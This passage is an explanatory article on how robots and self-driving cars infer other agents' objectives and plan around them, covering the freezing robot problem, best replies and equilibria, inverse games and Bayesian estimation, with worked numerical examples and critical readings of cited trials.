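# How robots infer other agents' objectives and plan around them, from shared roads to robot soccer

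## Planning among agents whose aims are unknown

A robot that drives in traffic, carries trays across a canteen or plays soccer has to choose its movements while the people and machines around it choose theirs. Roboticists call each of these decision-makers an agent. What an agent is trying to achieve is its objective, which engineers write as either a reward to maximise or a penalty to minimise. A robot's designers know the objective they gave it, but they seldom know the objectives of the other agents. The driver at the next junction may mean to turn left or go straight on, may be late for work, and may not have seen the robot. The problem has been a practical one since at least the late 1990s, when a robot called RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, counts it among the first major deployments of an autonomous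 robot among people whose behaviour was unscripted.

The traditional approach, at least in self-driving cars, is to treat other agents as moving obstacles. The car first predicts where each of them will go, then plans a path that avoids the predicted positions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) notes that the prediction may be very simple (each driver carries on at the present speed) or fairly elaborate, with a model of the driver learned from data. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) grant that this approach keeps a car physically safe but object that it makes the car defensive and hard for others to read. These problems arise because the car makes its prediction before choosing a path, so the prediction cannot account for how people brake, swerve or speed up in response to what the car does.

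In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016), a self-driving car tries to move into a lane where a human is driving. The car waits and merges behind if its planner models the human as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead if the planner models the human as someone who will brake in response. At an intersection, the same method made the car back up slightly to get the human to go first. Sadigh and colleagues had not programmed any such signal; it came out of the optimisation.

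### The freezing robot problem

On a road, a robot that treats other agents as obstacles mostly loses time, but in a dense crowd it may stop altogether. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*: once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes needless evasive moves, even though a usable path usually exists.

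Uncertainty is the obvious suspect. A planner that extrapolates each pedestrian separately grows less sure of their positions with every second it looks ahead, and the regions where somebody might be standing swell until they cover the floor. Several groups therefore worked on sharper predictions of individuals. Trautman argued in his thesis that sharper predictions cannot cure the problem, and the argument is short. Let f_R be the robot's path, f_1, …, f_n the paths of n people, and z everything the robot has observed so far. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost,

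J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) p(f_1, …, f_n | z) df_1 … df_n,

where c adds the length of the path to penalties for collisions, and p is the predicted probability of the people's paths. Now suppose the predictions are perfect. The integral collapses to a single value of c, the cost of threading a path between n other paths that nothing the robot does can alter. The floor stays the same size, so as n rises the free space runs out and even the best path becomes expensive. Uncertainty only adds to this, since it spreads each person over more of the floor. What is wrong is p itself, in which f_R does not appear. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder are enough to bring the fault out: a robot with excellent forecasts goes all the way round them, even when they would have let it through.

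Trautman's remedy was to model the robot as one more member of the crowd, with a joint distribution p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) that makes colliding paths improbable, so that the predicted paths bend around one another. The argument about rising n doesn't establish the density at which a real robot gets stuck, so he ran tests in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where a robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to cross six metres of floor. A planner that predicted each person's path independently was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%), and the joint planner was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19%). A joint planner with a cruder forecast of where each person was heading was unsafe in 25 of 89 runs (28%). This last result matters most for the argument, because the independent planner had better forecasts of individuals but was still unsafe more than twice as often.

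The trial has weak points. Trautman himself was the safety monitor, and a run counted as unsafe when he stopped the robot because he thought a collision was imminent. Many of the independent planner's failures happened beside the walls, where the robot crept along to avoid the crowd and could not steer precisely enough, so a room of another shape might have given a smaller difference between the planners. Above 0.8 people per square metre, which is close to shoulder to shoulder, neither approach was safe. The finding that robots freeze in crowds has held up better than any one figure from the trial. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, list later studies that reproduced freezing, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still treats it as a known problem in dense crowds.

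A robot can also expect too much of people. Trautman rejected a planner that assumes everyone will give way to whatever path it picks. That assumption would prevent freezing in theory, but it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation*, tested planners in simulation among 20 pedestrians who responded to a robot in view with an average probability of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3. ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), which relies on both parties to do some of the avoiding, collided in 3% of episodes with the most responsive crowd, 9% with the middle one and 22% with the least responsive.

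Simulated people can, however, make a planner look safer than it is. Trautman and Patel report that a learned planner with no collisions in its original simulation was unsafe in 17% of runs on recorded pedestrian data. They attribute the difference to simulated humans who are too willing to step aside.

There is still little field evidence for planning and predicting together. Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, drove a small wheeled robot around a Munich university campus with a planner that computes the robot's path and the reactions of the two people nearest to a collision in a single optimisation. The robot covered 6.73 kilometres in just under two hours, with 49 manual takeovers. More than half of those were on sidewalks, and Samavi and colleagues suspect this was because the robot could not detect downward steps. The robot had only about three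 people in view on average, and the team had not yet run a competing planner over the same ground. The trial shows that the method runs in real time on a real robot, but not whether it freezes less than the alternatives.

### Best replies and equilibrium

When each agent's best move depends on the other's, the two are in a game in the mathematical sense. A small example, with a single decision on each side, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. A robot and another agent approach a gap. The robot picks a speed u and the other agent picks a speed v, on a scale where 1 is the speed the robot would choose if it were alone. Their costs are

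robot: (u − 1)² + uv

other agent: (v − g)² + θuv

The first term penalizes each agent for departing from its preferred speed, which is 1 for the robot and g for the other agent. The second penalizes them for arriving fast at the same time, and θ is the weight the other agent gives this term. The robot knows its own cost function but has no direct knowledge of g or θ.

An agent's best reply is the action that serves its own objective best, given what the others do. To find the robot's, hold v fixed and differentiate the robot's cost with respect to u. The result, 2(u − 1) + v, is zero when

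u = 1 − v/2.

The same step for the other agent gives 2(v − g) + θu = 0, and so

v = g − θu/2.

Both costs curve upwards, so these are minima. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions (or policies, in longer games) from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In the gap example it is the pair of speeds at which both equations hold. Putting the second into the first gives u = 1 − g/2 + θu/4, and therefore, as long as θ is not 4,

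u = (4 − 2g)/(4 − θ) and v = (4g − 2θ)/(4 − θ).

With g = 1 and θ = 1, both agents travel at 2/3, and each pays 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Suppose the robot treats the other agent as a moving obstacle. It sees v = 1, predicts that v will stay at 1, and slows to 1/2. The other agent's best reply is 3/4. The robot's cost is then 1/4 + 3/8, or about 0.63, which is higher than at the equilibrium because the robot slowed too much. Its method would have been exactly right if θ had been 0, because an agent with θ = 0 drives at g whatever the robot does. As Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026) state in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, a player cannot simply predict the others and then optimise, since a change in its own plan may change the predictions. If the two agents keep replying to each other, though, the robot's speed goes from 1/2 to 5/8 to 21/32 and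 so on towards 2/3, with the error shrinking to a quarter of its size each round. Some planners find equilibria this way.

The calculation assumes that neither side moves first. If the robot can instead commit to a speed and count on the other agent to respond, it minimises (u − 1)² + u(1 − u/2), which gives u = 1. The robot goes through at full speed, the other agent slows to 1/2, and the costs are 0.5 for the robot and 0.75 for the other. The car that merged ahead of the human driver planned in a similar way. If the other agent keeps to its preferred speed of 1, the robot's cost is 1, twice what it planned for. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* proposes correcting the selfish version of this plan by adding to the robot's own cost the extra cost that its behaviour imposes on the other driver.

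Real encounters involve more than one decision, so they can be modeled as a dynamic game, in which several agents with their own objectives act over time and affect one another. Solving the game in full means finding a policy for each agent, which is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) models an autonomous car and a human driver this way and notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities needed to describe both vehicles. According to Jain and colleagues, most planners therefore look for an equilibrium between whole trajectories, with each agent fixing its full sequence of actions in advance. A robot can solve this smaller problem repeatedly as it drives.

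Games also differ in how far the agents' interests agree. In a cooperative game, all the agents share an objective. In a competitive game, such as a penalty kick, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The gap is an example, because both agents suffer if they arrive fast together, but each would rather the other slowed down. Much of driving is mixed-motive too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in busy traffic who will make room for a car crossing several lanes only if that car commits to moving on rather than staying put.

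The gap problem becomes cooperative if both agents take the sum of their costs as their objective. With g = θ = 1, the sum simplifies to (u + v − 1)² + 1. Its minimum is 1, compared with 10/9 at the equilibrium between selfish agents, who both drive a little too fast for their common good. Every point on the line u + v = 1 reaches this minimum, so the robot can go at full speed while the other agent stops, the reverse can happen, or both can go at half speed. The shared objective doesn't determine which of these arrangements to use, and if each agent goes at full speed expecting the other to stop, the total cost is 2. The agents can settle the choice with a convention, which is an arbitrary way of coordinating that works only if everyone follows it, like driving on the left.

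### Recovering a reward from behaviour

A robot that does not know g and θ can do none of this arithmetic until it has some estimate of them, and what it has to go on is behaviour. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards and recovers a reward from behaviour. A common form of it starts by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features,

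r = w_1 φ_1 + w_2 φ_2 + … + w_k φ_k,

where each φ measures something the agent may care about, such as forward speed or distance from other cars, and each w is the weight it gives to that feature. The researcher chooses the features, records someone doing the task, and then searches for weights under which the recorded actions would have been good choices. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) did this for three simulated driving scenarios with demonstrations from a single human driver. The other cars in the demonstrations followed precomputed routes, so the recordings contain one person adapting to traffic but no traffic adapting to that person. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* applied the technique to recordings of real traffic, and found that a term for courtesy helped to explain how people drive.

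People do not always take the best action, and a method that assumed they did would break on the first clumsy demonstration. The usual repair is to model the person as a noisily rational agent, one that picks better actions more often:

P(a | x) ∝ exp(β Q(x, a)).

Here Q(x, a) is the value of action a in situation x, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses good actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it chooses the best action almost every time. The formula is also called the Boltzmann model. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) use it with β = 1, so the probability of a human driver's action is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

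In the gap example, value is the negative of cost. Suppose the robot drives at 2/3, g = θ = 1, and the other agent can only stop, go at 2/3 or go at 1. These options have costs of 1, 0.56 and 0.67. With β = 1, the agent chooses them with probabilities of about 25%, 39% and 35%, which is close to choosing at random. With β = 10, it chooses the best reply, 2/3, about 75% of the time and almost never stops. If it can choose any speed, completing the square in its cost shows that its speed v follows a normal distribution with mean g − θu/2, the best reply, and variance 1/(2β).

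A robot can use that distribution to infer an agent's objective from its speed. Suppose the robot knows that g = 1 and β = 10, drives at 2/3, and observes the other agent at 0.7. An agent with θ = 1 would be about 2.4 times as likely to produce that speed as an agent with θ = 0, so the observation is evidence that the agent responds to the robot, but one reading is not enough to be sure. The model is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only mistakes that become rarer as their consequences for the agent get worse. A pedestrian looking at a phone who has not seen the robot makes the same mistake at every step, and the formula has no separate term for that.

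### Four answers to a loose ball

Two soccer robots on the same team stand equally far from a loose ball. If both go for it, they get in each other's way, and if neither does, the opponents take it. Researchers have developed four ways for a robot to plan when it does not know what its partner will try to do. First, it can watch the partner's first steps, infer which objective would make those steps a best reply (a problem that Jain and colleagues and others call an inverse game), and then solve the resulting game for its own move. Second, it can assign a probability to each of several types of partner, perhaps one that chases every ball and one that keeps its position, and update those probabilities as the partner moves. In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) describe this as the dominant approach among methods that sort unfamiliar teammates into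 types. Third, it can practice with many different partners until it can choose actions directly from what it observes, without explicitly inferring anyone's goal, much as the robot of Shen and colleagues learned to move among pedestrians without being told how responsive they were. Fourth, the two robots can agree before the match on a rule for which of them takes the ball and which takes the space behind it.

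## Inferring objectives by inverting a game

A driver who slows down beside a robot may like to drive slowly or may be making room for it. Both explanations fit the observed speed, but a driver who likes to drive slowly will stay slow whatever the robot does, while one who is making room will speed up again if the robot holds back. The robot has to solve an inverse game to tell them apart.

The main argument for explicit inference is that an agent's objective usually stays much the same throughout an encounter, even though its movements change from second to second as others move. A robot that knows the objective can therefore predict how the agent would respond to a plan nobody has tried yet, and it can compute the prediction and its own plan together. As Jain and colleagues describe it, the other agents' trajectories in the equilibrium are the robot's forecast, and its own trajectory is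 its best reply to them.

*LUCIDGames* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2020) adds practical reasons to infer objectives. About ten numbers can describe the objectives of the drivers nearby, and a game solver expands those into the hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe where the cars will go. The resulting forecasts obey the physics of cars and avoid collisions, whereas some purely learned predictors have forecast cars that slide sideways or collide. Fitting ten numbers also takes little data, so a robot can fit them to one particular driver within seconds instead of relying on a model of an average driver.

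### The gap example in reverse

Suppose the robot at the gap already knows that g = 1, so that the other agent would drive at 1 if it were alone. The robot is driving at 0.8 and observes the other agent at 0.6. If 0.6 is a best reply, it satisfies 2(v − g) + θu = 0, and so

θ = 2(g − v)/u = 2 × 0.4/0.8 = 1.

The robot now has a complete model of the game, so it can solve for both speeds at once. It changes its own speed to 2/3 and expects the other agent to speed up to 2/3 in response.

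A robot that took 0.6 as a fixed forecast would choose 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. The other agent's best reply to 0.7 is 0.65, so carrying out the plan makes the forecast wrong. The robot expected a cost of 0.51 but gets 0.545. That is still slightly less than its equilibrium cost of 0.556, because driving slightly faster than 2/3 makes the other agent slow down. At the equilibrium, the robot's plan and forecast agree, but its cost is not the lowest it could get.

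The calculation depends on knowing g. An agent with g = 0.6 and θ = 0 would also drive at 0.6, and a single observation cannot rule it out.

### From a cost function to an estimate

A full-size inverse game follows the same steps with more unknowns. It begins with a researcher, who writes a cost function and a set of constraints for every agent and leaves the unknown quantities open. For a simulated intersection, Jain and colleagues gave each car a cost that adds up, over a horizon of 15 time steps,

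‖p − p_goal‖² + 0.1‖a‖² + 400 max(0, d_min − d)³.

Here p is the car's position, p_goal its destination, a its acceleration and steering, d its distance from the other car, and d_min the distance below which the penalty starts. The constraints describe how a car can move. The robot does not know the other car's destination, so θ, which now stands for everything unknown in the game, consists of that destination's two coordinates. Because θ contains only these coordinates, the robot can infer where the other driver is going but not how close that driver is willing to pass.

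The next step turns the assumption that everyone is playing a best reply into equations. Write τ_i for the trajectory of agent i, J_i for its cost and h_i ≥ 0 for its constraints. An equilibrium then has to satisfy, for every agent at once,

∇(J_i − λ_i h_i) = 0, h_i ≥ 0, λ_i ≥ 0, λ_i h_i = 0,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the agent's own trajectory τ_i. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. The multiplier λ_i measures how hard the agent's cost pushes against a constraint. Suppose, for instance, that the other agent at the gap cannot reverse, so that v ≥ 0. With g = 1 and θ = 3, and the robot at u = 1, its cost would be lowest at v = −0.5. The constraint stops it at 0, and the first equation gives λ = 1. Where no constraint binds, λ is 0 and the conditions reduce to the best-reply equations used above. They are necessary conditions, so a point can meet them when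 only small changes fail to help an agent and a large one would.

The robot then looks for the parameters that make its observations most probable, a procedure that statisticians call maximum-likelihood fitting. At the gap, if the errors in v are normally distributed, this amounts to least squares. After several observations (u_k, v_k) with g = 1, the estimate is

θ = 2 Σ u_k(1 − v_k) / Σ u_k².

An error of 0.05 in a single reading of v shifts the estimate of θ by 0.125 if the robot is driving at 0.8, and by 0.5 if it is driving at 0.2. A stopped robot learns nothing about θ, because the other agent then drives at g whatever θ is.

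Traffic is harder because so much goes unseen. Cars disappear behind trucks, and no sensor on the robot can read another driver's pedals. Several earlier methods put the observed movements straight into the equilibrium conditions and chose the θ that left the smallest error, or residual. That requires a complete record of every agent's states and control inputs. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations*, proposed estimating the trajectories along with the objectives:

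maximise p(y | x) over θ and x, where x must satisfy the equilibrium conditions for θ.

The observations y can now be noisy and incomplete, since the equilibrium conditions fill in what the sensors missed. Suppose a bystander at the gap knows the robot's cost function and that g = 1, but sees only that v = 0.6. By assuming an equilibrium, the bystander can infer that θ = 4(1 − v)/(2 − v), or about 1.14, and that the robot is driving at 0.7. The resulting description is complete but wrong in this case, because the robot was driving at 0.8 and had not yet settled on its own best reply.

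Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023), in *Online and offline learning of player objectives from partial observations*, tested the approach in simulated traffic with varying numbers of cars, where it recovered preferences such as desired speed and the distance drivers keep from others. They report that it handled noise, missing quantities and missing time steps better than existing methods. However, its optimisation problem is harder to solve. Residual methods often lead to a convex problem, which has no false minima, while the constrained version is nonconvex even when the dynamics are linear and the cost functions are quadratic. Peters and colleagues cite a single-agent comparison by Menner and Zeilinger (2020) in which residual methods still did worse on these linear-quadratic problems.

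The last step is to repeat all this while driving. The 2021 solver worked only on encounters that had already finished. The 2023 version fits one continuous trajectory. The earlier part has to match the robot's observations, and the later part is the forecast. The robot carries out the beginning of its plan, takes new readings, and solves the problem again over a window shifted forward in time, a method called receding-horizon planning.

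### Open-loop and feedback equilibria

Peters and colleagues assume an open-loop equilibrium, which is an equilibrium between whole trajectories. In a feedback equilibrium, each agent instead has a policy and chooses each action after observing where everyone is. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same objectives can lead to quite different behaviour under the two equilibria. In one of its examples, a leader wants to bring a follower to a certain place, and the follower wants to catch the leader. A one-dimensional version of this example can be solved by hand.

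The leader and the follower both start at position 1 on a line. In each round, each is penalized by the square of the distance it moves. The follower is also penalized by the square of its distance from the leader, and the leader by the square of the follower's distance from 0. In the open-loop game, the follower has already fixed its moves, so the leader can't change them. Moving would only increase the leader's penalty, so it stays at 1. The follower is already at the leader's position, so it stays there too.

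Now suppose the agents play two rounds and observe each other's positions before each one. In the second round, the follower will close half of any gap between them. This gives the leader a reason to open a gap, so it moves 5/14, or about 0.36, towards 0 in the first round. The follower moves 3/14 in the same round and 1/14 in the next, ending at about 0.71. Leading occurs only in the feedback equilibrium, because only there can one agent's move influence what another does later.

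Drivers often lead each other in this way, for example by edging forward to see whether the other car will wait. A robot that solves open-loop games can still respond to surprises by replanning, but each new plan assumes that nobody will react to anything after it begins. Peters and colleagues defend the open-loop model as a fair description of people who cannot see ahead or do not bother to. An open-loop equilibrium is also much easier to compute than a feedback equilibrium, because in a feedback equilibrium the policies at each time step depend on the policies at all later ones.

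Assuming the wrong kind of equilibrium can also lead to inferring the wrong objective. Li and colleagues simulated two vehicles, a leader that tries to guide a follower into a target lane. The leader's cost function had one weight for its own lateral position, with a true value of 0, and another for the follower's distance from the target lane, with a true value of 8. Under the open-loop assumption, the second weight has no effect on the leader's motion, for the same reason that the leader on the line stayed at 1. So if the leader steers towards the target lane, an open-loop fit can explain this only by giving the leader a preference about its own position that it does not have.

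The feedback solver of Li and colleagues starts from a guess at the costs and the starting positions. It finds an approximate feedback equilibrium by repeatedly replacing the game with a simpler one that has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. It then adjusts first the starting positions and then the costs to bring the predicted trajectory closer to the data. In the two-vehicle test, the solver had no speed data, and both vehicles were out of view for 9 of 40 time steps. Li and colleagues added noise at ten levels and compared their solver with the open-loop method of Peters and colleagues. The feedback solver's costs predicted movement from new starting positions more accurately, also in a three-vehicle test. But the simulated vehicles were playing a feedback equilibrium, so the comparison shows what goes wrong when an open-loop method is applied to players using feedback strategies, not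 which description fits human drivers better. The solver also worked only on recorded encounters, and Li and colleagues left its use inside a moving vehicle to later work.

### Estimating objectives while driving

LUCIDGames was built to run in real time. It estimates the other drivers' parameters with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking quantities that sensors cannot measure directly. The robot represents its belief about these parameters as a normal distribution, with a mean and a covariance. At each time step, it picks a small set of guesses spread around the mean, solves a game for each one, and predicts where all the cars should be one step later. It then compares these predictions with where the cars actually are. The mean shifts towards the guesses that gave better predictions, and the covariance usually shrinks. The robot then plans its own motion by solving the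 game at the new mean. The filter also widens the belief slightly at every step so that it can track a driver whose aims gradually change.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave each driver three unknowns: desired speed, desired lane, and an "aggressiveness" parameter that sets the penalty for being near other cars. The filter needs 2q + 1 guesses for q unknowns, so with two other drivers it has to solve games for 13 guesses at every step. A 16-core processor solved them in parallel and updated the plan on average about 132 times a second with two vehicles in the scene, 38 with three and 11 with four. Individual update times varied a great deal. With four vehicles, they averaged 87 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 94, so some updates must have taken far longer.

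The tests covered overtaking, merging from a ramp and passing an obstacle, with 50 simulated runs of 12 seconds. The median error in desired speed fell by a factor of 100 and the error in desired lane by a factor of 20, but the error in aggressiveness only halved. This is because the proximity penalty is zero while the cars are far apart, so their behaviour carries no information about the penalty's weight. Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that this hardly matters in practice, because the weight doesn't affect anyone's path until the cars come close, and then it shows in their behaviour. That is true of the forecast at each moment, but the robot can't learn how a driver behaves at close range until it is already near them.

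The filter's three-second forecasts were initially off by about 4 metres, but after roughly one second it predicted about as well as a planner given the true objectives. Le Cleac'h and colleagues also compared it with a much cruder method, which assumes that each car continues in a straight line at constant speed. That method had beaten several more elaborate models in an earlier study of highway data. The game-based forecast helped most where cars had to get out of each other's way. Its error was about half that of the straight-line forecast when cars had to steer round an obstacle, and its advantage was also substantial in merging. For overtaking, it was only slightly better.

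The method makes the strong assumption that the other drivers know everyone's true objectives, including the robot's. Without this assumption, the robot would have to estimate the other drivers' estimates of its objectives. In experiments, Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave the simulated drivers noisy knowledge of one another's objectives, and the filter still worked. However, those drivers solved the same kind of game as the robot, with costs of the same form.

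### When several objectives fit

A normal distribution has a single peak, which suits a quantity like desired speed but not a choice between turning left and going straight. The peak may fall between the two destinations, on a traffic island. Maximum-likelihood fitting has a related weakness, since it returns one answer however little evidence there is. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a robot meets an oncoming car at an intersection. Before the car begins to turn, its movements fit many destinations about equally well, so the fitting procedure may return almost any of them. Here it returns straight ahead, and the robot starts across. The other car then turns left, and by the time the estimate changes, the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

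Their remedy is to estimate the whole distribution of objectives given the observations, including what the robot knows about drivers in general before it has seen this one. Bayes' rule gives that distribution in principle:

p(θ | y) ∝ p(y | θ) p(θ).

Maximum likelihood uses only the first factor. The second factor, the prior, has to come from data. Computing the posterior exactly would mean solving games for every possible θ. An earlier method, a particle filter, approximated it with many guesses, but had to solve an equilibrium problem for each guess while the car was driving. Jain and colleagues do the heavy computation in advance, using a method that several of them first presented in 2024.

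The method trains two neural networks with a game solver attached. The first network, the encoder, turns an observed trajectory into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers with no predefined meaning. The second, the decoder, turns a sample from that distribution into game parameters, which in the intersection example are the coordinates of the other car's destination. The solver then computes the equilibrium trajectories for those parameters. Training adjusts both networks so that the computed trajectories match the recorded ones, while a second term in the training loss keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard normal distribution. Passing samples from that standard normal through the decoder then gives the prior over game parameters. This is a variational autoencoder with a game solver in place of part of the decoder. The training data doesn't need to include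 the drivers' destinations, because the decoder can reproduce the recorded trajectories only by supplying destinations that explain them.

Training by gradient descent requires knowing how the equilibrium changes when θ changes, and a solver that searches for an answer does not supply this directly. The method gets it from the equilibrium conditions, which must still hold after a small change in θ. At the gap with g = 1, the conditions are 2(u − 1) + v = 0 and 2(v − 1) + θu = 0. Differentiating both with respect to θ gives

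2u′ + v′ = 0 and 2v′ + θu′ + u = 0.

At θ = 1 and u = 2/3, the solution is u′ = 2/9 and v′ = −4/9. If the other agent cares slightly more about arriving together, it slows down and the robot speeds up by half as much. Solving two linear equations takes much less computation than solving the game again for a slightly different θ, and the same holds for large games. After about 14 hours of training on a desktop computer, the networks could draw 1,000 samples of the other car's destination in about 7 milliseconds without solving any games, though the robot still has to solve a game to choose its own path.

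For the main test, Jain and colleagues simulated the intersection 1,500 times. The other car turned left or went straight with equal probability, and the robot saw only that car's positions and headings over the last 15 time steps. A run counted as a collision if the cars came closer than they ever did when the robot knew the true destination. The table gives the share of runs that counted as collisions in the two groups where the other car turned left.

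| How the robot chose its plan | Other car arrives first | Robot arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian estimate, planning for the whole distribution | 0.0% | 0.86% |
| Bayesian estimate, planning for the most probable destination | 0.78% | 2.24% |
| Maximum likelihood from a random starting guess | 17.05% | 7.59% |
| Maximum likelihood starting from a draw from the prior | 16.28% | 6.03% |
| A draw from the prior, with no inference | 17.83% | 7.59% |

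The bottom three rows are surprising. Fitting the other car's destination by maximum likelihood was hardly safer than picking one at random from the prior and ignoring the car's behaviour. In the group where the other car arrived first, the percentages correspond to 22, 21 and 23 collisions in 129 runs, so the differences among those three methods mean very little. Starting the search from the prior made almost no difference, because the search still ignored the prior. The two Bayesian methods avoided nearly all the collisions. Most of the improvement appeared even when the robot planned for a single destination, so in the more dangerous group the gain came mainly from the Bayesian estimate, and hedging between hypotheses added little.

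The safer plans were no slower overall. When the other car turned left and arrived first, the Bayesian methods also had lower costs than maximum likelihood. When it went straight, the robot that planned for the most probable destination did best, and the one that planned for the whole distribution was slightly too cautious in a few runs.

The evidence that the inferred objectives are accurate is mostly illustrative. Jain and colleagues plot how flat the likelihood is before the other car commits itself, but do not report an average error in the estimated destination. A separate highway simulation gives a clearer illustration. One car follows another in a single lane, and the robot has to infer the rear car's preferred speed. If the front car is faster, the rear car can drive at that speed, and the method returns a narrow distribution around the correct value. If the front car is in the way,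 the method correctly returns a broad distribution with two peaks, close to its learned prior, because the rear car's actual speed is then weak evidence of its preferred speed.

The simulation gave the method advantages it would not have in real traffic. The simulated driver solved the same kind of game as the robot, with a cost function of the form the robot assumed. The test drivers also chose their destinations with the same probabilities as the training drivers. Because the method relied so heavily on the prior, a town where drivers turn left more often than in the training data would be a harder test.

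Jain and colleagues also tested the Bayesian method with and without a camera image in the driving simulator CARLA. They did not include maximum likelihood in this comparison. In one set of 500 runs per version, car colour stood in for turn signals, so blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. When a left-turning car arrived first, the robot had no collisions with the image and a collision rate of 1.57% without it. In another set, colour carried no information, but trucks could not turn left. The image reduced collisions with left-turning cars from 1.73% to 0.58%. With so few runs, each of these differences amounts to a handful of collisions or fewer. The steering results are more convincing. Without the image, the robot swerved away from oncoming trucks that could only go straight, and recognised what they were doing only once they had nearly passed. With the image,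 it could drive straight on. Costs were otherwise about the same for both versions. The image was a view from above, which a car on the road would not normally have.

### Larger groups and less rational agents

All the methods so far assume that agents play exact best replies, apart from noise in what the robot observes. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, relax this assumption and combine it with feedback equilibria. In their game each agent minimises its cost plus a penalty,

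λ D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the agent's policy, π_ref is a reference policy meant to represent realistic behaviour, and D_KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from the other. The reference policy follows the noisily rational model. A large λ keeps agents close to it, and a small λ leaves them free to optimise. The new element is that λ depends on distance, rising from 0.5 in open space to 5 next to an obstacle or another agent. Liu and colleagues reason that in tight spots agents should stick more closely to familiar behaviour.

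The inverse half of the framework is a neural network that takes the recent trajectories of all the agents, and a map if there is one, and outputs the weights in each agent's cost function. Training uses 500 demonstrations and up to 30 alternative trajectories for each. It adjusts the network so that the demonstrated trajectory has a lower cost than the alternatives, and adds a penalty for rule violations such as leaving the lane.

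Liu and colleagues simulated four tasks, with 50 trials of each. In three of them, groups of 2, 4 or 20 agents had to swap places, and in the fourth, five cars merged on a highway. They compared their method with KLGame (an earlier version with a fixed λ), the open-loop solver of Peters and colleagues, and a planner that predicts constant speeds and then plans around them. Each cell gives the number of collisions, followed by the average distance from the true trajectories.

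| Task | Liu and colleagues | KLGame | Open-loop inverse game | Predict, then plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents swap places | 0; 0.13 | 0; 0.15 | 0; 0.12 | 0; 0.12 |
| 4 agents swap places | 2; 3.21 | 3; 3.27 | 6; 7.25 | 2; 5.22 |
| 20 agents swap places | 4; 18.63 | 7; 21.35 | 15; 32.44 | 12; 28.92 |
| 5 cars merge | 0; 11.03 | 2; 13.20 | 3; 16.09 | 6; 15.26 |

With two agents, the choice of method made no difference. With larger groups, the new method did better than the others, although it had only one to three fewer collisions per task than KLGame. The last two columns complicate the case for explicit inference. In the merging task, the open-loop inverse game had fewer collisions than the planner that predicts first and plans afterwards, but with 4 and 20 agents swapping places it had more collisions and larger errors. If predictions and plans have to come from one game, it should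 have beaten that planner there too. Accounting for the interaction does not help if the equilibrium or the estimated costs are wrong enough.

The figures need some caution because the demonstrations were simulated rather than recorded from people, and the team that designed the new method also ran the competing ones. Liu and colleagues write that the swapping task produced no collisions in 500 trials, but their own results show two collisions for four agents. They define the error in the recovered objectives as one minus the cosine of the angle between the true and estimated weights. This cannot exceed 1 when all the weights are positive, yet they report values as high as 6.51. The trial therefore supports claims about trajectories and collisions, but not about how well the method recovers what agents want.

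Liu and colleagues also tested their method outside simulation, in trials where two small TurtleBot robots and one person swapped places or crossed paths. The robots had no access to the others' goals. Planning took 35 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100 milliseconds available. The policies had been trained beforehand on joystick demonstrations by people. Liu and colleagues present the paths from these trials but do not compare their method with another planner or report the number of failures.

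## Keeping a belief about a partner's goal or type

An inverse game can mislead a robot when the assumed costs or equilibrium are wrong, and a robot can often manage with much less knowledge. At a loose ball, it only has to know whether its teammate is going for the ball or staying back, not the teammate's exact weights for speed, effort and collisions. Updating the probabilities of these two options takes a few multiplications and doesn't require the teammate to be playing a best reply to anyone.

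How sure a robot must be of its teammate's goal before acting depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the team scores 1 if exactly one robot goes for the ball, 0 if both do and −1 if neither does. Let p be the probability that the teammate is going for the ball. If the robot goes for it, its expected score is 1 − p. If it covers the space behind instead, its expected score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Covering is better once p exceeds 2/3, so a robot that is 70% sure its teammate is going has no reason to wait until it is 99% sure.

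### From steps to goals

The robot needs a rule for turning movements into probabilities. Bayes' rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

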